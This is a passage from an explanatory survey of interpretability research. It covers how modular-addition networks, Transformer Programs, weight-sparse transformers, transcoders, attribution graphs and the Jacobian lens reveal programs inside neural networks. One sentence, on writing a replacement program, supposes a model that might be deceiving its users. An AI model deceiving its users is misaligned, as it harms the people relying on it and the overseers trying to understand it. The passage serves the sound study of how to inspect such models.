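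Compact proofs can also show which step of an explanation is missing. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' activations contain the products in the trigonometric identities, but not how ReLU neurons, which do not multiply their inputs together, produce them. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons together approximate an integral, and used this to bound the network's error far faster than by trying every input. The approximation is similar to estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin strips.

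### One template for all the variants

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more general algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem breaks a problem with a large modulus into several with smaller ones. For example, because 91 is 7 × 13, any number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. A remainder of 3 when divided by 7 narrows the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so a number with both remainders must be 10.

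This does not work exactly for 113, which is prime, but the circles give an approximate version. On circle 14, the neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25, then 1 and 33, so a neuron that is active on that part of the circle narrows the answer down to a set such as 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Another circle gives a different set that also contains 17, and with enough circles, 17 is the only number in every set. In the table of scores for 50 + 80, for example, circle 14 could not rule out 25, but circles 35 and 52 could.

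The researchers also calculated how many circles a network needs. If it uses *m* frequencies chosen at random for addition modulo *n*, and

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1),

then with probability at least *ρ*, the right answer beats every other by more than *δm*. For *n* = 113, *ρ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four circles are enough for at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. The required number grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and the researchers found the same slow growth in trained networks over a wide range of moduli.

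To test the template, McCracken and colleagues trained ordinary networks and transformers with one to four layers, including the Clock and Pizza designs, under many settings. They then fitted simple waves to the neurons and replaced the neurons with those waves. In most cases, the networks still answered everything correctly. In deeper transformers, the later layers also needed more complicated waves. With a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to use the frequencies that match those cosets.

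The template connects modular addition to the cosets that Stander and colleagues found in card shuffles. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that it extends to every group, but they tested only addition. They cannot explain why networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use about *n*/2 frequencies, while adding a layer or learned embeddings reduces the number to roughly log *n*. They ask whether such networks learn something that researchers, themselves included, have missed.

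Whether these networks share one program depends on how much detail the program has to include. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a search algorithm that one programmer implements with a queue and another with a linked list. At that level of detail, the Clock and the Pizza are the same program. But only the Pizza gives weak scores to numbers that are nearly opposite each other, so someone who wants to know where a network is likely to fail needs a more detailed description.

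### Many programs for one network

The rival accounts of card shuffling were largely compatible, but rival accounts in other cases may not be. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could systematically search the possible explanations. They found that several different circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes this result as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits. The result holds whether researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network.

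The exclusive-or network *y* = ReLU(*s*) − 2 ReLU(*s* − 1), where *s* is the sum of the two inputs, illustrates the problem. On binary inputs, its first neuron is 0, 1 or 2 and its second is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Here are two readings of it:

```
count = x1 + x2                 either = x1 or x2
both  = x1 and x2               both   = x1 and x2
return count - 2*both           return either and not both
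```

Both programs give the right answer for all four inputs, but an intervention might distinguish them. If you run the network on 0 and 1 but replace the first neuron's value with 2, its value when both inputs are 1, the network outputs 2. The left-hand program also gives 2, while the right-hand one gives "true", or 1. If the exact output matters, only the left-hand program passes this test. But if any output above 0.5 counts as a 1, as it might in a classifier, both programs pass this test and every other swap of this kind. So two programs can both pass even thorough interventions, and how many programs pass depends on how closely their outputs have to match the network's.

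Tests of this type belong to a framework called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a mapping from its variables to parts of the network. The researcher then changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks that the two still agree. If they agree for every change, the algorithm counts as an accurate high-level description of the network.

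The weak point is the mapping. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that if the mapping can be any function, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network. For example, if a network's activations differ for every input, a complicated enough mapping could identify the input from the activations and calculate the value of the algorithm's variable. When the researcher changes that variable, the mapping could pick an activation that makes the network produce the required output. The match would be perfect, but the mapping would be performing the algorithm's computation.

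### Restricting the mapping or grouping the programs

One remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Many researchers allow only linear ones, so a variable must correspond to a direction in the activations. In the modular-addition network, a linear mapping can read off the cosine and sine of a number's angle on each key circle, but not the number itself. This restriction would therefore favour the trigonometric program over `return (a + b) % 113`, which gives the same answers but does not describe the network's steps. But a network might store a variable in a more complicated way, and a linear mapping would then miss a program that the network does run.

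Compact proofs offer a less arbitrary restriction. A researcher can use any mapping, but the calculation it needs to make an algorithm fit adds to the length of the proof, just as tables and constants add to a program's description length.

Another reply is that it may not matter which program someone extracts, as long as the possible programs are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets researchers test whether two networks work the same way without knowing how either works.

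The method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour being studied. It then checks whether each variant's activations are more similar to those of the network it came from or the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, neither should be consistently closer, and the score approaches 1. If every variant is closer to its original, the score is 0.

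The researchers first tried this on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers from each. Four of the programs sort the list, and two count its numbers. Pairs of transformers built from the same program scored high. Pairs built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorter and one counter averaged 0.01. The method can therefore measure degrees of similarity, which suits cases like the Clock and the Pizza better than a yes or no.

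They also compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the task of working out which of two people receives something. Earlier researchers had found that each family uses its own circuit for this. Models within a family averaged 0.73 for one family and 0.92 for the other, compared with 0.13 across families. If such results hold up, researchers could study a model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn about this task to one with 2.8 billion.

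However, two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and the researchers could not say why. The method also requires knowing which parts of a model are irrelevant to the task, and for this comparison the researchers relied on circuits that others had already found. A high score shows only that two networks work alike. Someone still has to figure out what at least one of them is doing, and even a careful team can easily get that partly wrong, as happened with the card-shuffling networks.

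## Networks and programs built to be readable from the start

Researchers could disagree about the card-shuffling networks partly because nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to keep its parts separate or easy to name. Other researchers restrict the network in advance so that people can write out what it learns as code or trace it through a few connections, and then measure how much ability it loses. These experiments test whether readable systems can do the same work as unreadable ones, not whether a program can be extracted from a network trained in the ordinary way.

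### Transformer Programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so that its weights convert directly into Python. A Transformer Program gives each variable its own slot in the residual stream, and each head or layer writes its output to a new slot, whereas a standard transformer adds all outputs together. Each attention head reads three variables, which determine what it looks for, where it looks and what it copies. A table pairs each value of the first variable with exactly one value of the second, and the head attends only to the nearest match. The ordinary neurons become lookup tables with two inputs, and some extra heads count matches.

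Gradient descent cannot adjust all-or-nothing choices directly, so the researchers trained probabilities over the options, gradually sharpened them, and kept the most likely option at the end. The resulting Python program gives the same outputs as the final network by construction.

In a small demonstration, the network had to complete strings such as "a1b2b2a" with the number that followed the last letter when it appeared earlier (here, 1). It learned to do this perfectly with two heads, using much the same method that Huang and colleagues later extracted from an ordinary network that copied lists.

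The researchers then tried seven harder tasks, with at most 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. The line counts below are for the automatically shortened programs and include basic library functions.

| Task | Accuracy | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8% | 713 |
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 160 |
| Count how many tokens share each count | 98.4% | 423 |
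| Sort | 99.8% | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 733 |

A person can reverse a string of any length with three steps: find the position of the end marker, subtract the current position from it, and copy the token at that position. A Transformer Program with two layers can express this method, but training did not find it. On strings of up to 16 tokens, the network got about 24% of tokens right. When Friedman and colleagues set by hand which variables each part reads and what the attention heads match, and left the rest to training, accuracy reached 99.9% in two runs out of three and 80.8% in the third. So the main obstacle was finding the program, as Chollet would expect.

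In one of the sorting programs, training instead produced a collection of hints. For example, a head in the first layer attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. If it finds a 1, it raises the score for putting a 1 near the start. Many such hints together sort lists of eight tokens almost perfectly, although none of them is a sorting method. The result is close to the patchwork Chollet describes, written in legible Python. When the researchers doubled the maximum length and the number of different tokens, Transformer Programs fell more than 50 percentage points behind ordinary transformers on the worst task.

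Transformer Programs did better on a language task, labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The Transformer Program scored 76.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed names and false ones, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label. Both networks were tiny, so the result is weak evidence about larger language models. But it shows that the restriction need not reduce accuracy when many small clues are enough.

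### Formulas instead of lookup tables

Transformer Programs and a 2025 successor, Adaptive Transformer Programs, mostly work with variables that have a fixed list of values. In *Weights to Code* (2026), Zhang, Bi and colleagues built a version for continuous quantities, called the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream is a list of single numbers. Each attention head fetches one number from one position, and several very small networks each combine two numbers into a new one.

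After training, the researchers test whether each head always looks back a fixed number of steps, or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. They describe the small networks with symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. On a task that asks whether two neighbouring bits differ, this gave the following program, where *a* is the current bit and *b* the previous one:

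*v* = 3.57(*a* − 0.41)(*b* − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56*v* + 0.17*a* + 0.17*b*

Multiplying this out gives about 0.99*a* + 0.99*b* − 2.00*ab*, which the researchers round to *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. The task is exclusive-or again, but the formula computes a different function from the textbook ReLU network. When both inputs are 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 and the ReLU network gives 1.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, about the same as the 21 solved by MIPS, the earlier method for recurrent networks. They also closely matched five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle. However, Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their regression tool could not express, and one task they kept, about magnetism, ended at 2% accuracy. The researchers also expect tasks that combine information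 from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

The restrictions can even determine which program the network learns. For a simulated spring, it normally found

*y<sub>t</sub>* = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *y*<sub>*t*−2</sub> + *x<sub>t</sub>*,

where *x* is the input and *y* the output at each step. When the researchers hid the two most recent outputs, it found

*y<sub>t</sub>* = −*y*<sub>*t*−3</sub> + *x<sub>t</sub>* + *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>.

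Both formulas are correct, since applying the first to *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> and substituting the result gives the second. Here researchers chose the method in advance, whereas with modular addition they had to work out afterwards which of several valid methods a network used.

Symbolic regression had early successes in physics. In 2020, Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained networks on simulated particles, with a penalty that kept the signals between particles simple, and then searched for formulas that matched those signals. For particles joined by springs, they recovered a force proportional to *r* − 1, where *r* is the distance between two particles and 1 is the spring's natural length. They also found a new formula for the concentration of dark matter, which was more accurate than the network on data unlike the training data. The formula is a better theory for that reason, but its predictions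 differ from the network's, so it is a less faithful description of the network.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, make the formulas they learn easier to see. Each connection learns its own curve instead of a single weight, and the neurons only add. In one demonstration, a network recovered the formula exp(sin(π*x*) + *y*<sup>2</sup>). One connection learned a sine wave, another learned a parabola, and a third applied the exponential to their sum. A person can recognise each curve from its plot and replace it with the function it matches.

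Physics suits both methods because its laws are often short formulas relating a few measurable quantities that physicists have already named. Researchers looking for a formula for a language model's next word would have no such list of inputs to start from.

### Weight-sparse transformers

A looser restriction works for language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the number of connections in the network but not what it could compute with them. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They let every weight be non-zero at first, then tightened the limit over the first half of training until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. With so few connections, the network cannot easily spread a concept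 across many neurons, which leaves less room for superposition.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activations. Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Fixing only the circuit's parts at their averages badly damaged performance, so the model depends on them.

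One circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
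3. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. But its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so describing everything they do would require explaining another 32.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The full model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids it by comparing the brackets with the start marker.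 Predicting an unknown error is strong evidence for an explanation, because a description fitted to the model's correct answers would not have revealed the error.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. In the third, which tracks a variable's type, they could follow the main steps, but the components were only partly separate. They also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, which requires any two activations with the same description to be interchangeable. In addition, they gave the models a table with a score for every pair of neighbouring tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table holds about 4.2 million numbers. Each number is easy to interpret, but they all count towards the description length of the whole model.

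### The price of sparsity

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an equally capable dense model. If this held at larger scales, matching a dense model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Better software could reduce the gap but not close it, because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On NVIDIA's H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Sparse models cannot use the faster units well because their weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

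Making a model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made its predictions better and its circuits smaller. But the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability. They hope to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, from 2020, and to look for the same circuits in stronger dense models.

They also trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code ends in a colon had a smaller effect. If the method scales, a sparse model could serve as a readable copy of a network trained in the ordinary way. So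 far they have tested it on four-layer models, changing one signal at a time.

### How many single weights have an explanation

Studying small circuits for chosen tasks leaves most of a sparse model unexamined. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled non-zero weights and investigated when each one matters. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python rules describing those places. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current word is `import` or `from`.

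To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight, then restored it only where the rule applied. Suppose the model's average loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. The researchers required at least 75% of the effect where the rule applied and at most 25% when they restored the weight everywhere else. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text. They then repeated the test on ten samples of new text.

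| Model | Share of non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

The difference between sparse and dense models is large, and it held up when four different language models wrote the rules. Roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in sparse models had a reliable rule, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model had none. Some of these might follow rules that depend on meaning or on distant text, which the short Python rules could not express. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, so a full set of them would still not be a program. Drori, who trained the two story models, raised a further doubt in the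 title of a 2026 post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

### Writing a new program to replace the network

Another option is to replace the network without explaining it. The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse has proposed using large amounts of labour from language models to write an ordinary, readable program that does a network's job about as well. Under the five grades of success, this would be a newly written program.

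The main argument for the proposal is that it cannot be harder than fully interpreting a network. Anyone who fully understood a network could write its method down as a readable program for the task, and a programmer free to use any method may find an easier one. For reversing strings, the three-step method is far easier to write and understand than the 713 lines that training produced.

A strong chess player, human or machine, sometimes values a feature of a position only because positions with that feature tend to win. Supporters of the proposal reply that a rule can be understandable even if its only justification is statistical, as with the advice to start a maze from the end. This seems right for a rule such as "keep three pawns in front of the king", but it helps less if the program needs millions of rules whose effects depend on one another.

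A mixed program could avoid part of the problem. Programmers could write the search through possible moves as ordinary code, have language models write a thousand Python functions that detect features such as a pair of bishops, and train a small network to weigh them. The network would then have less to do, leaving researchers less to interpret. Only experiments can determine how much smaller the network could become without playing worse.

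A replacement also gives no information about the old network. If a particular model might be deceiving its users, a new program helps only if people switch to it, and they probably won't switch to a much less capable one.

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a related plan that still uses neural networks as a source of knowledge. AI systems would learn from data as they do now. Other tools would then extract what the systems had learned into ordinary code, and AI would search for a proof that the code meets a safety specification. People would not have to read all of the code or trust the AI that wrote the code or the proof, because a small, simple program can check a proof even if finding it was very hard.

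MIPS, which Tegmark helped develop, carried out the plan on a tiny scale when it extracted a program for binary addition and a verification tool proved the program correct. Addition has an exact specification, but nobody has written one for a task like giving harmless medical advice. A proof about code that acts in the world also depends on a model of the world, and an error in that model could make a valid proof useless. The plan is therefore most convincing for components with precise requirements, such as a program that controls access to a machine. The plan also depends on extraction, which has so far succeeded only on small networks.

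### Are symbols easier to read?

These proposals assume that code is easier to understand than weights. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argues that logic and program code are no more interpretable than a neural network when nobody knows what their terms refer to. A rule like `if raining: wet = True` seems clear because its author chose familiar words. If the names were `x17` and `x42`, the logic would be the same, but a reader would have to find out what each variable tracks. Olah said this is also the hard part of interpreting a network. Familiar names can even mislead, since nothing guarantees that a variable called `raining` is true only when it rains.

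The Transformer Programs support his argument. The program that labels names in news articles represents each word by four variables, each with 32 possible values. One value of one variable covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", a group that is easy to name. Another covers "German", "television", "Foreign" and "newspaper", and it's much less clear what those words have in common, though the Python code is equally tidy for both. Friedman and colleagues say that their larger programs can be complicated and unintuitive.

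Wentworth is right that symbols do not supply meanings, but discrete code can make the meanings easier to find. In one of the programs that check brackets, a later step checks for the value 13, which means nothing by itself. A reader can trace it back to a lookup table and see that 13 marks an opening bracket followed immediately by a closing bracket of the wrong type. In a dense network, the same information might be spread over hundreds of neurons that also have other functions.

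The blogger 1a3orn argued more broadly in 2023 that neural networks may be the most readable of the systems capable enough to matter. On this view, much of a language model's complexity comes from its subject matter. Any other system that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would also have to represent grammar, facts and people's intentions. There is little reason to expect such a system to be simpler, so people who complain about unreadable matrices are comparing networks with an alternative that does not exist.

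One reply is that this argument undermines itself, because if researchers can interpret a network, they can turn it into a readable system, so a readable system of equal ability exists. 1a3orn answers that translating a finished network does not mean anyone could have found the readable version directly. For instance, every ReLU network is equivalent to a decision tree, but a search among decision trees might never find the right one. Critics point to chess again, where people wrote useful evaluation rules by hand for decades before networks replaced them. They conclude that the symbolic route is slow but not hopeless. They may be right, but a slow route is little help if networks reach superintelligence first.

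Other critics accept that a fully readable alternative is unlikely to be competitive, but think networks are hard to read partly because of the networks themselves, not only the subject matter. Superposition makes networks harder to read than their task requires, and 1a3orn conceded that the original argument had understated this kind of difficulty. The smaller circuits in the sparse transformers support these critics, although the computing power those models need also supports 1a3orn's practical point that readable alternatives are unlikely to compete.

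Some researchers suggest a compromise in which developers build a system from several networks with fixed jobs and narrow channels between them. One network might model the world and another judge outcomes. People could then inspect what passes between the networks even if they could not read the networks themselves. 1a3orn supports such designs but expects limits on how far developers can divide a capable system, since flexible behaviour may need large parts that can do many jobs.

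## What has been found inside large language models

Commercial language models are far more capable than any network built to be readable. Researchers have three main ways to look for parts inside these models. They can rewrite a model's activations as a much larger set of features, trace how those features affect one another on a particular prompt, or split up the weights.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

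A sparse autoencoder takes in a layer's activations *x* and puts out a long list of feature strengths *f*, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activations from that list. In the most common version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖<sup>2</sup> + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*f<sub>i</sub>*|,

where *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding, the second penalises the use of many features, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

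Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the autoencoder has three features that point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild the activation (2, 2) from the first two features at a strength of 2 each, with a penalty of 4*λ*, or from the third at a strength of about 2.8, with a penalty of about 2.8*λ*. It uses the third because that penalty is smaller. The penalty favours the features that describe the activations most briefly, which may not be the ones the network computes with.

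Autoencoders never rebuild a model's activations perfectly. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

An autoencoder describes what a layer contains but not how the network computed it. A transcoder imitates the computation, taking in what a layer of neurons reads and predicting what that layer writes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. If *x*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the stream at layer ℓ and *y*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the output of that layer's neurons, the transcoder computes

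*a*<sup>ℓ</sup> = JumpReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> *x*<sup>ℓ</sup>),
*ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> = Σ<sub>*k* ≤ ℓ</sub> *W*<sub>dec</sub><sup>*k*→ℓ</sup> *a*<sup>*k*</sup>.

JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into 0 and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises

Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> ‖*ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> − *y*<sup>ℓ</sup>‖<sup>2</sup> + *λ* Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> tanh(*c* ‖*W*<sub>dec,*i*</sub><sup>ℓ</sup>‖ *a<sub>i</sub>*<sup>ℓ</sup>),

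where *c* is a constant. The tanh function climbs from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs hardly more than a moderately active one, and the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. To measure what the transcoders missed, they ran the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder in place of its neurons. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Some of the disagreement arises because each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers before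 it, so errors build up.

The list of features is also very long. Examining 30 million features for ten seconds each would take more than nine years without a break, and that doesn't include the connections.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features produced one particular output. To draw one, Ameisen and colleagues run the model on a prompt and make two changes to the version with the transcoder. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real neurons. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation at the values they had on that prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, so the contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

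*A*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> = *a<sub>s</sub>* *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub>,

the strength of *s* multiplied by the weight of all the direct paths between them. Adding up the contributions that reach *t* gives its value before the threshold.

With the error terms included, the output matches the model's exactly, but only because the researchers added those terms to make up the difference. The match is therefore no evidence that the features interact as the model's own parts do. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation may become inaccurate as soon as you move away from that point. They therefore test each graph by changing features in the real model and checking whether the predicted effects follow.

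About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then group similar features by hand, because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

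Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The method leaves three things unexplained: error terms that nobody can interpret, connections pruned from the graph, and why attention heads attend where they do. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph links each of these three letters to its word, but shows hardly any effect from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by steering attention, which the graph cannot show because it treats attention patterns as fixed. Anthropic has since extended the method to cover some of this.

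A graph is also a record of a single run. A programmer who logged every line a program executed on one input would learn nothing about the branches it skipped. To get closer to the program itself, Ameisen and colleagues calculated the weight between every pair of features regardless of prompt. Many of the largest weights made no sense, because millions of features share one residual stream and so affect each other on paper even if they are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together,

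*V*<sub>*ij*</sub> × E[*a<sub>i</sub>* *a<sub>j</sub>*] / E[*a<sub>j</sub>*],

where *V*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the original weight and E means the average over many texts, brought out many more sensible connections. But the result now describes the network together with the texts it reads, and some connections rank high although their original weight is tiny.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the order of steps. Since a feature can write directly to every later layer, a transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with several single-step ones that give the right answers but don't match the program the network runs. Experiments on a small logic network with a known circuit suggest that the sparsity penalty can encourage this.

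### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues developed in 2025, starts from the weights. What goes in is a trained network with a sample of its inputs, and what comes out is a set of simpler weight matrices that add up to the original ones. Training looks for components such that the network needs only a few of them on any given input. A two-by-two matrix shows the idea:

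```
3 1     2 2      1 -1
1 3  =  2 2  +  -1  1
```

The first component responds only to the sum of the two inputs and the second only to their difference. If the inputs are always either equal or opposite, the network needs only one component at a time. Splitting the same matrix into its two rows would require both components for nearly every pair of inputs, so the method would return the first split.

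The components account for essentially all the weights, so the remainder here is the change in the network's output when researchers remove the components that the method classifies as unimportant for a given input. The method is closer to reverse compilation than a transcoder is, because it decomposes the network's own weights instead of training a substitute. But the 2025 experiments used small networks with known mechanisms, so they provide no remainder for a large language model.

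### Inference in steps

Some of what these methods have found looks like a program with variables. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In principle, the model could have memorised a similar sentence. The graph instead shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". As code, this would be

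```
capital_of(state_of("Dallas"))
```

To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital almost unchanged, as expected from the line of code. The line omits a shortcut in the graph from Dallas to Austin, which works alongside the two steps. When the researchers substituted something other than a US state, they sometimes had to activate its features more strongly to change the answer, so the slot for the state does not work equally well with every value.

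In a second experiment, Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could change the operation, the word it applies to and the output language separately, like the three arguments of a function. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. But the replacement took effect only at about four times the synonym features' natural strength. Also, one crucial link in the circuit, from "opposite" to "large", runs through attention patterns that the graph leaves out.

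The model also seems to store a value well before using it. In rhyming couplets, features for a possible last word of the second line, such as "rabbit", became active at the end of the first line. When the researchers activated the features for a different word at that point, Claude ended the second line with that word in 70% of 25 poems. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

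Yang and colleagues (2025) describe attention heads that handle variables more explicitly. In the sequence "cup lamp cup, dog tree dog, pen sky", the next word should be "pen", because the third word in each group repeats the first. They report that some heads turn each word into an abstract marker for its role, others apply the rule to the markers, and a third set turns the result back into a word. As evidence, they copied the heads' outputs between prompts in which the words play different roles or follow different rules, and found that the answer changed to match. These heads work on roles that any word can fill, whereas Huang and colleagues' program for copying lists compared the tokens themselves. However, the task tests only an abstract rule, so the results give little evidence of how often models use such heads on ordinary text.

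### A shared workspace

The strongest evidence for something like variables came in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that it could put into words. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

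*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final,*t′*</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub>],

where *h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *h*<sub>final,*t′*</sub> is the stream in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small push at one place changes what the model is about to say. Averaging it over a thousand texts removes what is peculiar to each text and leaves a general tendency to say a particular word. Applying *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> to an activation and then converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words for that layer. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens and the patterns it finds the J-space.

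For the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of "spider" and how much of "ant" the activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

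Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, so the model had used "spider" before it arrived at "8". This answers the objection that the pattern for "spider" might already contain some of the pattern for "8", in which case both swaps should work at the same depth.

Many functions in a program can use the same variable. To test for this in the model, the researchers swapped France for China in the same way in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 functions of countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them, since it has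 exactly one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

Longer calculations also leave visible traces. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing any steps. In the lens, 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 followed some layers later, and 49 arrived only near the end. Interventions at those depths confirmed the order. At this level the model is running a three-line program:

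```
x = 4 + 17
y = x * 2
z = y + 7
```

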